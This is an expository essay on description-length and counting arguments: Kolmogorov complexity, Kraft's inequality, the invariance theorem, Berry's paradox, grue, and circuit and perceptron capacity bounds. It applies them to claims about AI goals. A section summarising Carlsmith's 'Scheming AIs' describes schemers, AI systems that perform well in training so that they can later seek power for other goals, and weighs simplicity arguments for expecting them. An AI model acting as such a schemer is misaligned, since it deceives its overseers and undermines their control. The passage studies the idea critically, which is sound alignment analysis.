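# Description-Length and Counting Arguments about Concepts and Goals

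## What is counted, and the theorem the arguments rest on

A description-length argument is based on the number of bits it takes to state something. A counting argument uses the number of items of a kind to support a conclusion about what is possible or probable. The two usually appear together because both rely on the same fact. Only finitely many descriptions are shorter than a given length, so only finitely many things can have a description that short. Mathematicians have used this fact since the 1960s to make sense of the preference for simple theories. Writers on artificial intelligence have used it to argue that a model cannot represent most concepts, that human values cannot be stated briefly, and that training will probably leave a system with a goal nobody intended.

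The arithmetic itself is beyond dispute. Nearly all the disagreement is over what people add to it.

### Bits, codes, concepts and goals

A bit is either 0 or 1, so a string of n bits can take 2^n values. A code specifies what certain strings, called code words, stand for. In *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) describe a sender and a receiver who agree in advance on a decoding function, which maps each code word to exactly one object, though several code words may map to the same object. Their example is the teleprinter, which had 32 symbols to send (26 letters and six special characters) and so needed five bits per symbol, since 2^5 = 32. The description length of an object under a given code is the number of bits in its shortest code word.

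In machine learning, a concept is a rule that sorts every possible case into "in" or "out". Two rules that sort every case the same way are the same concept, even if they are worded differently, so a concept amounts to the set of cases it lets in. For example, the textbook *Machine Learning* (Mitchell, 1997) treats learning when somebody enjoys a sport as finding the set of days on which the answer is yes. If we list N cases in a fixed order and write 1 for "in" and 0 for "out", a concept becomes a string of N bits. There are therefore exactly 2^N concepts over N cases, and whatever holds for strings of N bits holds for them.

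A goal is a rule that ranks or scores outcomes and that an agent's choices serve. If there are M outcomes and no ties, there are M! possible rankings (M × (M−1) × … × 1). For 24 outcomes, there are about 6.2 × 10^23 rankings, and specifying one takes about 79 bits. A cruder goal that only divides outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable is a concept, and specifying it takes one bit per outcome. Both kinds of goal have a finite list of candidates, so the same counting argument applies to both.

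### The counting theorem

How many binary strings are shorter than n bits? One string has no bits at all, two have one bit, four have two, and so on up to the 2^(n−1) strings of n−1 bits. Call the total S:

S = 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1)

Let S = 1 + 2 + … + 2^(n−1) be the number of binary strings shorter than n bits. Doubling gives 2S = 2 + 4 + … + 2^n, and subtracting S leaves S = 2^n − 1. There are 2^n strings of exactly n bits, one more than S, so in any code at least one of them has no description shorter than itself.

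The version people use concerns larger savings. If a string of n bits shrinks by more than k bits, its description has fewer than n − k bits. Only 2^(n−k) − 1 such descriptions exist, and each decodes to at most one string, so less than a 2^−k share of the 2^n strings can shrink this much. Fewer than one string in 1,024 shrinks by more than 10 bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than 20. This bound doesn't depend on n, so it holds for strings of 50 bits and of 50 billion bits.

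The proof relies on only one fact about the language, that each description decodes to at most one thing. Lengths depend on the language to the extent that a designer can give a favourite string a one-bit name. But however clever the design, there are only so many short names, and a name given to one string can't also be given to another.

Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, proves a form of the theorem that covers any finite set. Of m objects, which may be strings, concepts, goals or chess games, at least m(1 − 2^(1−v)) need log2 m − v bits or more. The bound also holds if the decoder already has some other text (side information) before the description arrives, because each description still leads to at most one object. The extra text can change which objects have short descriptions, but it can't raise the limit on how many do.

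### The shortest program

Kolmogorov complexity measures description length in programs for a universal computer, which can imitate any other computer when given the right instructions. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and halts. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. It is appealing because a universal computer can run any other workable description method by adding a fixed-length set of instructions for imitating it. The values of K(x) for two universal computers therefore differ by at most a constant that is the same for every x.

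The first million binary digits of π have a tiny K. A program that prints them needs a fixed procedure for computing π, plus the number one million, which takes about 29 bits in Grünwald and Vitányi's encoding. For a record of a million coin tosses, almost certainly no program is much shorter than the word "print" followed by the record. Grünwald and Vitányi extend the definition to sets and functions. The complexity of a finite set is the length of the shortest program that lists its members and stops, and the complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. A concept can be treated as either a set or a function.

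Conditional complexity, K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. The record of a million tosses has a complexity of about a million bits, but given a copy with every bit flipped, a program of a few bits can restore it. If y is a list of m objects, any object on the list has a conditional complexity of at most about log2 m bits, enough to give its position, and by Gács's bound most of them have nearly that much.

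No program can compute K. A short program for x gives an upper bound on K(x), but finding the exact value requires ruling out every shorter program. Gács proves that this is impossible in general, using an argument modelled on Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest number that takes more than a hundred words to define" defines that number in about a dozen words. He also shows that if a formal theory proves only true statements of the form "the complexity of x is greater than m", then m cannot be much larger than the length of the theory's axioms. So although nearly all long strings are incompressible, such a theory cannot prove this of any particular string beyond a certain length.

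### From code lengths to probabilities

Suppose 0, 00 and 000 are all code words. Then the message 0000 might mean 00 twice, or 0 followed by 000. In a prefix-free code, no code word is the beginning of another, so this ambiguity cannot arise. Let 0, 10, 110 and 111 stand for the numbers 1 to 4. The message 0111100 can only mean 1, 4, 2, 1, and the receiver knows where each word ends without looking ahead. Putting the length of a million-bit string before the string itself, so that the receiver knows where it ends, adds only about 40 bits.

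Kraft's inequality is the constraint that 2^−(length), summed over all the code words in such a code, is at most 1. For the four words above, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so there is no room for a fifth. To prove the inequality, we match each binary string with the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion starts with that string. A string of L bits covers an interval of length 2^−L. Two intervals overlap only if one string is the beginning of the other, which a prefix-free code forbids. The code words' intervals therefore don't overlap, and their lengths add up to at most 1. Conversely, any lengths that satisfy the inequality are the word lengths of some prefix-free code, which we can construct by laying out the intervals from the left, longest first, and reading off the string for each.

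This is the counting theorem once more, with all the lengths handled together. A one-bit code word uses up half the budget.

According to *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010), Levin, Gács and Chaitin brought the idea into complexity theory in 1974 and 1975 by requiring that the programs form a prefix-free set. The theorem on compression still holds, because those programs are still binary strings and there are no more of them than before.

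That requirement lets us turn lengths into probabilities. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed basing a sequence's prior probability on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine produce it. Solomonoff (2013), in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, which dates back to a 1984 workshop, spells out the procedure. Each time the machine reads a bit of input, we flip a coin and feed it 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A given program of L bits turns up with probability 2^−L. No program is the beginning of another, so two programs can't both turn up on the same run, and their probabilities add. The probability that the machine outputs x is then the sum of 2^−L over all the programs that output x. (Solomonoff's version counts every output that begins with x.) The length-weighted prior gives each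 program of L bits a weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight.

Without the prefix-free condition, the sum can be infinite because, as *Machine Learning of the Prime Distribution* (2024) explains, one program p for x easily yields others, one for each whole number k, each about log2 k bits longer than p. Their weights are roughly the weight of p times 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and that series has no finite total. With the condition, Kraft's inequality caps the sum at 1, and the sum stays a little below 1 because some sequences of coin flips never make the machine halt.

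Gács proves that the sum of 2^−length over all programs for x, including the very long ones, is at most a constant times its largest term, 2^−K(x), so an object with a great many long descriptions must also have a short one.

Grünwald and Vitányi call the resulting distribution "a rigorous form of Occam's razor". It is rigorous in that its definition is exact and the theorems about it are true. The derivation does not establish whether the world, or a training process, picks its rules the way coin flips pick programs. In discussing codes in general, they caution that the link between code lengths and probabilities is a formal correspondence, and that someone may use a code that suits one distribution when the outcomes come from another.

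### Good days for tennis

*Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (Yudkowsky, 2008) works through an example small enough to count by hand, adapted from Mitchell's textbook. The concept to learn is "good days on which to play tennis". Each day has a sky (sunny, cloudy or rainy), an air temperature (warm or cold), a humidity (normal or high) and a wind (strong or weak), so there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible days.

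Suppose the learner writes its concepts in a format with four slots, each holding either a required value or a question mark, which accepts any value. For example, {?, Warm, High, ?} accepts every warm, humid day. There are 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 ways to fill the slots, and the concept that rejects every day makes 109. Picking out one of them takes about 6.8 bits. But a concept can be any set of days, and the 24 possible days form 2^24 = 16,777,216 sets, so picking out one of those takes 24 bits. The format can express about one concept in 154,000.

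"Sunny or warm" is one of the concepts the format leaves out. Eight days are sunny, twelve are warm and four are both, so the concept accepts 16 days. The number of days a filled-in format accepts is 1 or 3 for the sky, multiplied by 1 or 2 for each of the other attributes, so it can be 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 or 24, but not 16.

"Sunny or warm" is short in English, but the format can't express it because it has no "or". Adding one would fix this case but not the general problem, because in any language fewer than one in 1,024 of the tennis concepts has a description shorter than 14 bits.

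The restricted format leaves out some concepts, but it makes learning possible. Yudkowsky's learner gets three examples. Two are good days, both sunny, warm and humid, one with strong wind and one with weak. The third is a bad day that was rainy, cold, humid and windy. Six of the 109 concepts fit these examples, and all six reject every cold day without sun, so the learner can classify seven days that were not among its examples. With the full space, it becomes what Mitchell calls an unbiased learner, one whose hypothesis class (the set of rules it can consider) contains every set of cases. The three examples then settle only three days and leave 21 open, so 2^21 = 2,097,152 concepts still fit. For each of the 21 days, exactly half of those concepts include it, so the learner still has no basis for classifying any day it hasn't been given.

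The gap widens very quickly. LessWrong's wiki entry *Superexponential Conceptspace* gives the general rule that n yes-or-no attributes make 2^n possible cases and 2^(2^n) concepts. Forty attributes make 2^40 cases, about 1.1 trillion, and 2^(2^40) concepts, a number with some 331 billion digits. A typical one of these concepts takes about 1.1 trillion bits to state, so no description of it is much shorter than a list of the verdicts on every case. The restricted format grows far more slowly. *Classification (Categorization)*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, counts 3^n + 1 concepts in it, so specifying one takes about 63.4 bits when n = 40. Yudkowsky accordingly remarks that 64 examples would be enough to find the right concept, if each example ruled out half of those remaining and if the right concept was in the format. He concludes that people only think about highly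 regular concepts, and that learning is nearly all inductive bias, meaning the restrictions a learner has before seeing any data.

### Four conclusions, and what each one needs

People draw at least four different conclusions from counts like these, and none of the four follows from the theorem alone.

One is that a given machine cannot represent most concepts. The theorem covers the scarcity of short descriptions but puts no limit on the machine. For that, the argument needs a premise that everything the machine can represent has a description of at most B bits in one fixed language, for some known B. Once that is in hand the result is brutal. A memory of a trillion bits is only about 9 per cent smaller than 2^40 bits, and yet it has room for fewer than one in 2^99,000,000,000 of the concepts over forty attributes. (Whether anybody wanted the missing ones is another matter. "Most" gives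 a patternless list of half a trillion cases the same standing as "even numbers".)

A second conclusion is that a short rule that fits the data is probably right, because there are few short rules. Gács illustrates this with an example he credits to Levin. In some country the ruling party wins 30 elections in a row, and in every second result the third digit of its vote share is the corresponding digit of π. The chance of all fifteen digits matching in fair elections is one in 10^15. The government can reply that nobody would have thought of betting on π beforehand, but there are so few simple rules that one could have bet on all of them. If the π rule takes 20 bits, there are fewer than 2^21 rules that short, and the chance that any of them would match all fifteen digits by luck is about two in a billion.

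This works only if the language was fixed before the results came in. Otherwise, someone could design a language afterwards in which the observed digits have a short description. It also shows only that the rule's fit to the results is not a coincidence. Concluding that the rule will hold at the next election requires a further premise, either that new cases come from the same source as the old ones and there are enough old ones for a rule of that length, or that a prior such as the length-weighted one is the right starting point.

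The claim that human values have no short statement is about one particular goal, while the theorem is about most items on a list. Nearly every concept over forty attributes needs a trillion bits, but "the first attribute is a yes" needs only a handful. The argument therefore needs some reason to think that human values resemble a typical item, such as a history that put many independent pieces of information into them. A strict proof is too much to hope for, given Gács's limit on what formal theories can prove about complexity. A single short statement that worked would refute the claim, but failed attempts to find one support it only as far as people searched well.

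The last conclusion is that one kind of goal is more probable than another because there are more goals of that kind. The missing premise is one that assigns probabilities to the goals. The usual candidate is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when nothing is known to favour one of them. In the tennis example, if all 16,777,216 concepts are equally likely, the chance that the true one is among the 109 is one in 154,000. If the 109 together get half of the probability, the chance is one in two, although the counts are the same. For a trained system, the argument therefore depends on how training selects among the goals that fit its data. It also depends on what counts as one goal, since anyone can split a goal into a thousand slight variants and multiply its count without changing the system.

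## Fixing the language before counting

The counting theorem holds for any language in which each description decodes to at most one thing. Many arguments about description length start from everyday English, which isn't such a language. English has finitely many words, and so finitely many phrases of under twenty words, but no rule settles which of those phrases describe something or what each one describes. Without such a rule, we can't check a claim like "Most concepts have no description of under twenty words" by counting.

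### Berry's paradox

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) measures descriptions in syllables. "Fifty-two" describes 52 in three syllables, and "ten to the ten" describes 10,000,000,000 in four. If English has s different syllables, at most s^21 numbers have a description of twenty syllables or fewer. There are infinitely many whole numbers, so some have no such description, and one of these is the smallest. But "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less" describes that number in nineteen syllables.

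Up to the last sentence, this is an ordinary counting argument. There are finitely many phrases and more objects than phrases, so at least one object is left over. The counting is correct, but the phrase contains the word "described", so what it picks out depends on what every short phrase picks out, including the phrase itself.

A formal language avoids the circle because we fix its symbols and decoding function before asking what has a short description. With the four-slot format for tennis days, for example, the phrase "the first set of days, in some agreed order, that the format cannot express" picks out exactly one set. This creates no contradiction because the phrase is in English, not in the format.

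The same separation works for far stronger languages. In a 2007 contest at MIT to name the larger number, the philosopher Agustín Rayo chose the smallest number bigger than any finite number that can be named in first-order set theory with a googol (10^100) symbols or fewer. This is nearly Berry's phrase, but Rayo's definition needs a stronger, second-order language, so it isn't one of the expressions it refers to.

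### Real numbers without definitions

A popular argument extends the counting to infinite collections. A collection is countable if a list (first, second, third and so on) can include every member. Definitions are finite strings of symbols, so there are only countably many. Cantor proved that the real numbers are not countable. Therefore, the argument goes, some real numbers have no definition.

Hamkins, Linetsky and Reitz (2011), in *Pointwise Definable Models of Set Theory*, call this the math-tea argument, after the sort of occasion where one hears it. (Hamkins's eight-year-old son, they report, claimed that he could describe any number, as long as somebody told him the number first.)

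The argument is sound within a fixed structure. A language that can express only the order of the real numbers can't define any of them, because shifting every number by the same amount preserves the order. With addition and multiplication, exactly the algebraic numbers become definable, meaning the roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients, such as √2. Adding further vocabulary, such as the integers or the sine function, makes more numbers definable. Which numbers are definable depends on the structure, but each of these structures defines only countably many, so it leaves out nearly all the reals.

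The math-tea claim is broader, though. It concerns numbers that nobody could define using any of mathematics, so we have to consider definitions over the whole universe of sets. To count the definable reals there, we have to match each one to a formula that defines it, which requires expressing "x is the object that formula ψ defines" within set theory. No single formula does this for every x and ψ because, as Tarski proved, a language this strong cannot define truth for its own sentences.

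Hamkins and colleagues show that this seriously damages the argument. If the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) are consistent, then they have models (structures in which all the axioms hold) where every object, including every real number, has a definition. The simplest construction starts with a model in which some formula orders all the sets so that whenever a formula has solutions, one of them comes first. We keep the objects that have definitions and discard the rest. If a formula about kept objects has a solution in the original model, its first solution also has a definition, so we have kept it. Every statement about the kept objects is therefore true in the smaller model exactly when it is true in the original. This means each kept object's definition still works in the smaller model, so every object there has a definition.

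Seen from outside, the smaller model is countable, since it has no more objects than there are definitions. Cantor's theorem still holds inside it, because the model contains no list of all its reals. It also contains no function from reals to their definitions, since that would supply such a list. Inside the model, then, there are countably many definitions and uncountably many reals, even though every one of its reals has a definition.

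This does not prove that every real number is definable. Any uncountable model contains objects without definitions. Hamkins and colleagues refute only the inference that some reals must be undefinable because there are uncountably many reals and countably many definitions. They still hold that some reals are undefinable in any model with access to a map from objects to their definitions. Models in which everything has a definition are not rare, however. In *Every countable model of arithmetic or set theory*, Hamkins (2022) proves that every countable model of the ZF axioms can be extended to one.

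With 24 days and a written decoder, we could print the map from descriptions to sets as a table, with each description beside the set it stands for. Someone who argues about "all the concepts that people could ever describe, in any language" has no such table, and therefore has no count of those concepts.

### The invariance theorem

If we fix a language, we need a reason to choose it over another. The usual answer is that the choice matters little because, by the invariance theorem, description lengths in any two universal languages agree up to a constant. The theorem's proof shows that this constant is the length of a translator between the two languages.

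Let U and V be universal computers, and write K_U(x) and K_V(x) for the lengths of the shortest programs for x on each. Let t be a translator, a piece of code that makes U treat whatever follows as a program for V. If q is the shortest program for x on V, then t followed by q is a program for x on U. The shortest program on U can't be longer than that, so

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |t|,

where |t| is the length of t. A translator t′ in the other direction gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + |t′|. If c is the larger of |t| and |t′|, the two complexities differ by at most c. Neither translator depends on x, so the same c works for every string. Bédard's example is that the shortest LISP program and the shortest Python program for a string can differ in length only by a fixed amount, whatever the string.

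The proof implicitly assumes that the program is entered once, unaltered, after the translator. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) describes a machine that violates this assumption. To run a program q, a user must enter qq, and any other input produces 0. The machine can still compute everything that U can, but every program's length doubles, so no constant bounds the difference in length. The theorem therefore needs what Vitányi calls an optimal universal machine, a condition that excludes designs like this one.

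Actual translators vary greatly in size. In binary lambda calculus, an exceptionally terse language, programmers have written an interpreter for the language itself in 232 bits, one for the toy language Brainfuck in 893, and one for a well-equipped LISP in 163,654. Even small differences in notation affect the size. In *The Limits of Mathematics*, Gregory Chaitin shows that on a machine built around LISP no string x has complexity above 2|x| + 140. The 140 bits encode a routine of 20 characters at seven bits each. An alternative version of the work uses notation that requires four more brackets, which raises the constant to 168. The book version states the same bound with a constant of 469.

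A constant of 1,000 bits is large enough to reverse which of two rules counts as simpler. Suppose that on U the shortest program for rule A has 400 bits and the shortest for rule B has 900. A is simpler by 500 bits, and the length-weighted prior makes it roughly 2^500 (about 3 × 10^150) times as probable as B. Suppose another machine, V, prints B and stops if the first bit of its input is 0, and runs the rest of the input on U if the first bit is 1. On V, the shortest program for B has one bit and the shortest for A has 401, so B is roughly 2^400 times as probable as A.

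V is as universal as U. To imitate V, U needs a translator that contains the 900-bit program for B and some instructions about the first bit, say 1,000 bits in total, or 125 characters of text. If B's program is too long to store whole, V can store its first 900 bits, which makes the program about 900 bits shorter and would normally overturn a lead of 800. A 1,000-bit translator can therefore reverse a ranking based on a smaller difference.

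The margin of safety has to be larger, because changing languages may shorten B and lengthen A at the same time. The two inequalities guarantee the order only if the gap exceeds |t| + |t′|, which is 2,000 bits if each translator is 1,000 bits long.

*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes the same trick of giving one long program a very short name. It also considers a machine built to produce strings of zeros less often than any other strings of the same length. On that machine, a string of zeros would count as the most complex string.

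The choice of language matters little for very long objects. According to *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I*, Kolmogorov thought that all reasonable languages would give nearly the same complexity for the text of *War and Peace*. The novel runs to millions of bits even after compression, so a translator of a few thousand bits makes little difference. But *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) warns that in practice the constant can be arbitrarily large, and the rules and goals that people want to compare are usually short. Vitányi makes a related criticism of attempts to estimate the complexity of very short strings from the outputs of many small machines. The complexities in those experiments were below about 20 bits, while he puts the constant in the theorem behind the method at far more than 100.

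### Grue, and the ugly duckling

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised the same difficulty for ordinary words in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). For some future time t, a thing is grue if it is examined before t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But the first implies that emeralds not examined before t are green, and the second implies that they are blue.

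Whether "green" or "grue" has the shorter definition depends on which words the language starts with. In our vocabulary, the definition of "grue" is longer because it includes a date. But let "bleen" be the reverse of "grue", meaning blue if someone examines the thing before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define green as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", so their definition of green would include the date. The invariance theorem doesn't settle which vocabulary to use, because a translator between the two takes a couple of one-line definitions, and the advantage in dispute is also only about one line. Goodman proposed favouring words with a record of successful use in past predictions, and David Lewis later argued that some properties are simply more natural than others. Both reasons for preferring "green" come from outside the logic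 of the language.

Satosi Watanabe proved a more general result in *Knowing and Guessing* (1969), the ugly duckling theorem. In Andersen's story the duckling stands out among the other birds. Watanabe showed that if we count every possible predicate equally, no bird stands out. Take three birds, two swans and a duckling, with swan A and the duckling on the left bank of a river and swan B on the right. There are 2^3 = 8 ways to sort them into "yes" and "no", and each has a predicate:

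| Predicate | Swan A | Swan B | Duckling |
|---|---|---|---|
| is a bird | yes | yes | yes |
| is a swan | yes | yes | no |
| is on the left bank | yes | no | yes |
| is a duckling or is on the right bank | no | yes | yes |
| is a swan on the left bank | yes | no | no |
| is on the right bank | no | yes | no |
| is a duckling | no | no | yes |
| is on both banks at once | no | no | no |

The two swans share two predicates, "is a bird" and "is a swan". Swan A and the duckling also share two, "is a bird" and "is on the left bank", and swan B and the duckling share two as well. In general, a predicate that is true of two particular objects out of n can be true or false of each of the other n − 2, so any two objects share 2^(n−2) predicates. Any two of the 24 tennis days therefore share 2^22 = 4,194,304 concepts, however different their weather.

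To classify things, we have to give some predicates more weight than others. One way is to use description length, which favours "is a swan" over "is a duckling or is on the right bank". But it favours whatever the language has short words for. Suppose the language has two basic words, "swan" and "left", and we judge likeness by those. The swans agree on "swan", and swan A and the duckling agree on "left". Swan B and the duckling agree on neither, so they are the least alike.

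We can now replace "swan" with a single word, "lefan", meaning "swan on the left bank". Neither swan B nor the duckling is a lefan, swan A and the duckling are both on the left, and the two swans differ on both "left" and "lefan". The two swans are now the least similar pair, although the birds haven't changed. The new vocabulary can still express "swan" for these three birds, but only as a compound (a swan is either both left and lefan, or neither).

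Some weightings are still better than others. A person in a jungle, for example, does well to weight "tiger" heavily. The theorem only rules out deriving a classification from the predicates alone, so anyone who presents a classification has weighted the predicates, and we can ask where those weights came from.

### Code, parameters and prior probability

People mean several different things by the description length of a trained neural network. Joe Carlsmith separates these meanings in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether training is likely to produce schemers. Schemers are AI systems that perform well in training so that they can gain power later for a different goal. One argument for expecting schemers is that training favours simplicity and that schemers can have simpler goals. Carlsmith thinks such discussions are often vague about what "simple" means.

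Evan Hubinger, whose version of the argument Carlsmith examines, measures simplicity by the length of the program we would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. Carlsmith calls this re-writing simplicity. It depends on the choice of language, and although people often dismiss the difference as "only a constant", he isn't sure when the constant matters. The measure also assumes that we can describe what the network does more abstractly than by listing its weights. If we can't, the rewritten program is about as long as the network itself.

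Carlsmith often prefers parameter simplicity, which is roughly how few parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) a network uses to encode the algorithm. He leaves open how to measure it. It is attractive because it doesn't require choosing an outside programming language, and because parameters are a real constraint in training, since a network that needs fewer for one job has more left for others. I think some dependence on the choice of language remains, though, if the same algorithm takes more parameters in one network design than in another.

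Trivial simplicity, by contrast, is only another name for prior probability. Carlsmith imagines a town of a thousand people, each equally likely to be the murderer. "The murderer is a man" has a prior of about one half, so establishing it takes about one bit of evidence. "The murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" might fit only ten people, in which case establishing it takes about 6.6 bits. If we call the first hypothesis simpler for this reason, then "simpler hypotheses are more probable" is true by definition and supports no further conclusion. Occam's razor makes a real claim only if we first measure simplicity in some other way.

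This slide is easy to make because of Kraft's inequality. Any probability distribution defines a code in which an outcome of probability p gets a codeword of about −log2 p bits, so any process is more likely to produce outcomes with shorter descriptions in the code built from its own probabilities. Carlsmith suspects that the Levin bound, which people cite to explain why networks with random parameters tend to implement simple functions, is empty for a similar reason, though he notes that Mingard, who works on the question, disagrees. He finds more substance in experiments where complexity is measured independently, with a standard compression method, and simpler functions still turn up more often.

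He thinks much of this talk reflects simplicity realism, his name for the view that all the measures imperfectly track one objective quantity. He grants that different measures often agree, but he doesn't want to assume the view, and without it, anyone making an argument about simplicity has to say which measure they are using.

### Why the shortest program stays out of reach

Even with the language fixed, no program can compute K. Suppose a program M could compute K(x) for every x. Then we could write another program that uses M to search all strings in order and prints the first whose complexity is above some number B. By Bédard's count, M and the surrounding instructions take a fixed number of bits, and B takes about 2 log2 B + 1. If the fixed part is 1,000 bits and B is 2,000, the total is about 1,023 bits. This program would then print a string that no program of 2,000 bits or fewer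 can print, which is a contradiction, so M cannot exist.

This is Berry's paradox turned into a proof. "The first string with complexity above 2,000" describes a particular string, but the description is not a program, and no method can turn it into a program that short.

We can't just run every shorter program and see what it outputs, because some never stop and no general method identifies which. Bédard gives the example of a short program that checks the even numbers one by one and halts if it finds one above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. It halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, which mathematicians have been trying to settle since the eighteenth century.

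We can approximate K(x) from above, but no computable procedure converges to it from below. In the procedure Vitányi describes, we run every program up to about the length of x for t steps, record the length of the shortest one that has printed x, then increase t and repeat. The recorded length never rises and eventually reaches K(x), but there is no general way to tell when it has.

Vitányi also reports that, given a string of n bits, an algorithm can produce a list of roughly n^2 candidates that is certain to include a description at most a constant number of bits longer than the shortest. The algorithm can't identify which candidate that is.

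In practice, people often use the size of a compressed file as an estimate of description length. Vitányi defends this for natural data, assuming that such data contain no hidden mathematical constructions and that a good compressor finds most of the regularities. The assumption fails for the first million binary digits of π, which an ordinary compressor would leave at about a million bits.

Upper bounds also don't give a ranking. If the best known programs for A and B are 400 and 900 bits long, B may still have an undiscovered 300-bit program. These difficulties come from universal languages, not from counting itself. In the tennis format, or any other language whose decoder always stops, we can find the shortest description by trying descriptions in order of length, given enough time.

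### Checking a claimed length

Take a claim of the kind that comes up in arguments about AI goals: "maximise hydrogen" is a simpler goal than "follow instructions honestly". Before relying on it, a reader can ask:

1. What is the language, and what does each description decode to? "Maximise hydrogen" is two words of English. A program for it has to settle what counts as hydrogen, where, and over what period.
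2. What comes free? If the agent already has the concepts of hydrogen and honesty, the relevant figure is the conditional complexity, and the long definitions drop out of both sides.
3. Who chose the language, and when? Someone who chose it after deciding which goal should win could have given that goal a one-bit name.
4. Is there an actual description of the stated length? If so, the figure is an upper bound. If not, it is a guess. A claim that the honesty goal has *no* short description needs a separate argument.
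5. Is the gap larger than the two translators together? Carlsmith's estimate that singling out one of 2^50 concepts takes about 50 bits on average leaves room only for gaps far smaller than most translators. They mean something only in the network's own code, if we know what that is.
6. Did anyone measure the length without using the probability? If "simple" meant "likely to come out of training", the claim can't also be a reason to expect that training will produce the hydrogen goal.

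## Showing that a model cannot represent most concepts

Fixing a neural network's architecture largely settles which description language to use, because each setting of the parameters then describes exactly one function from inputs to outputs. If the parameters take up B bits, there are 2^B settings, so the network can represent at most 2^B functions. This capacity bound covers every setting, including those that no training run would reach.

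A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 128 billion bits. A concept over 37 yes-or-no attributes assigns yes or no to each of 2^37 cases, about 137 billion, so the model can represent fewer than one in 2^(9 billion) of these concepts. With 36 attributes there are only 69 billion cases, and this counting argument rules out no concepts. For text, the argument applies even to very short prompts. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) allows 10^15 three-token prompts, so specifying a typical yes-or-no rule for them takes nearly 8,000 times as many bits as the model has.

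B has to include the bits for everything that can vary, including the network's design, a long prompt or a connected database if somebody may choose those too. A prompt of a million tokens adds about 17 million bits, which hardly matters next to 128 billion, but a large database might matter a great deal.

Allowing the model some mistakes doesn't help much. About 2^(0.47N) concepts differ from a given one on at most a tenth of the N cases, so 2^B settings can come that close to at most 2^(B + 0.47N) concepts. To come that close to even half of all concepts, the model needs about 0.53N bits. For the model above, this raises the threshold from 37 attributes to 38.

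### Shannon's count of circuits

Claude Shannon used the same comparison in *The Synthesis of Two-Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949) to work out how much hardware a function needs. He counted the contacts in relay circuits. The modern version counts logic gates, which take two bits and output one. A gate outputs 0 or 1 for each of the four possible input pairs, so there are 2^4 = 16 kinds of gate.

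A Boolean function of n inputs is a concept over n yes-or-no attributes, and there are 2^(2^n) of them. To describe a circuit with s gates, we number the gates and state each one's kind and the sources of its two inputs. Each source is one of the n circuit inputs or one of the s gates. That allows at most 16(n + s)^2 descriptions per gate, and the last gate supplies the output, so there are at most

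(16(n + s)^2)^s

circuits. (Some of these descriptions wire the gates in loops and compute nothing, but overcounting does no harm here.) Picking out one circuit therefore takes at most s(4 + 2 log2(n + s)) bits.

Now let s = 2^n/(2n). Since log2(n + s) is then about n − log2 n − 1, the description takes about

2^n × (1 − (log2 n − 1)/n)

bits. This falls short of 2^n by an amount that grows without limit, so circuits of that size compute a vanishing share of the functions. With 20 inputs, for example, a circuit of 26,214 gates takes about 874,000 bits to describe, while a function takes 1,048,576. Fewer than one function in 2^174,000 has a circuit that small.

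The count includes each circuit once for every way of numbering its gates. Dividing by roughly s! removes these duplicates and raises the bound to about 2^n/n gates. The bound can't rise much further, because Oleg Lupanov showed in 1958 that about 2^n/n gates are enough for any function. A typical function therefore needs about as many gates as the hardest one, or some 10^28 gates for 100 inputs.

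### Weights with unlimited precision

On an actual computer, weights are stored in finitely many bits, so B is finite. If weights were ideal real numbers with infinitely many digits, B would be infinite and a bound based on B would exclude nothing. Thomas Cover's function-counting theorem of 1965 still gives a bound in that case, because it counts functions, regardless of how many weight settings produce each one.

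The theorem concerns a threshold unit, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. This divides the space of cases with a flat boundary. There are infinitely many such boundaries, but moving one slightly doesn't change the unit's output for any case until the boundary crosses one.

Let C(N, d) be the number of ways that a boundary through the origin can split N points in d dimensions, where no d of the points and the origin lie on a common boundary. Suppose we add another point. Every existing split remains possible, with the new point on one side or the other. A split becomes two splits if some boundary that produces it can pass exactly through the new point, since a tiny tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a point uses up one dimension of freedom, so this happens for C(N, d−1) of the splits. Therefore

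C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1).

One point allows two splits, and working upwards from there gives

C(N, d) = 2 × [C(N−1 choose 0) + C(N−1 choose 1) + … + C(N−1 choose d−1)],

where C(a choose b) is the number of ways to pick b things from a. If N is at most d, this comes to 2^N, so the unit can sort the points in any way at all. If N = 2d, it comes to exactly half of 2^N. After that the share collapses. A unit with 1,000 real-valued weights can produce every way of sorting 1,000 points, half the ways of sorting 2,000, and about one in 100,000 of the ways of sorting 2,200.

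For a unit with n yes-or-no inputs, the threshold acts as one more weight, so d = n + 1, and the cases are the 2^n corners of a cube. With three or more inputs, too many corners lie on the same plane for Cover's formula to be exact, but it still gives an upper bound.

| Inputs | All functions | Cover's ceiling | Functions a threshold unit computes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 14 | 87.5% |
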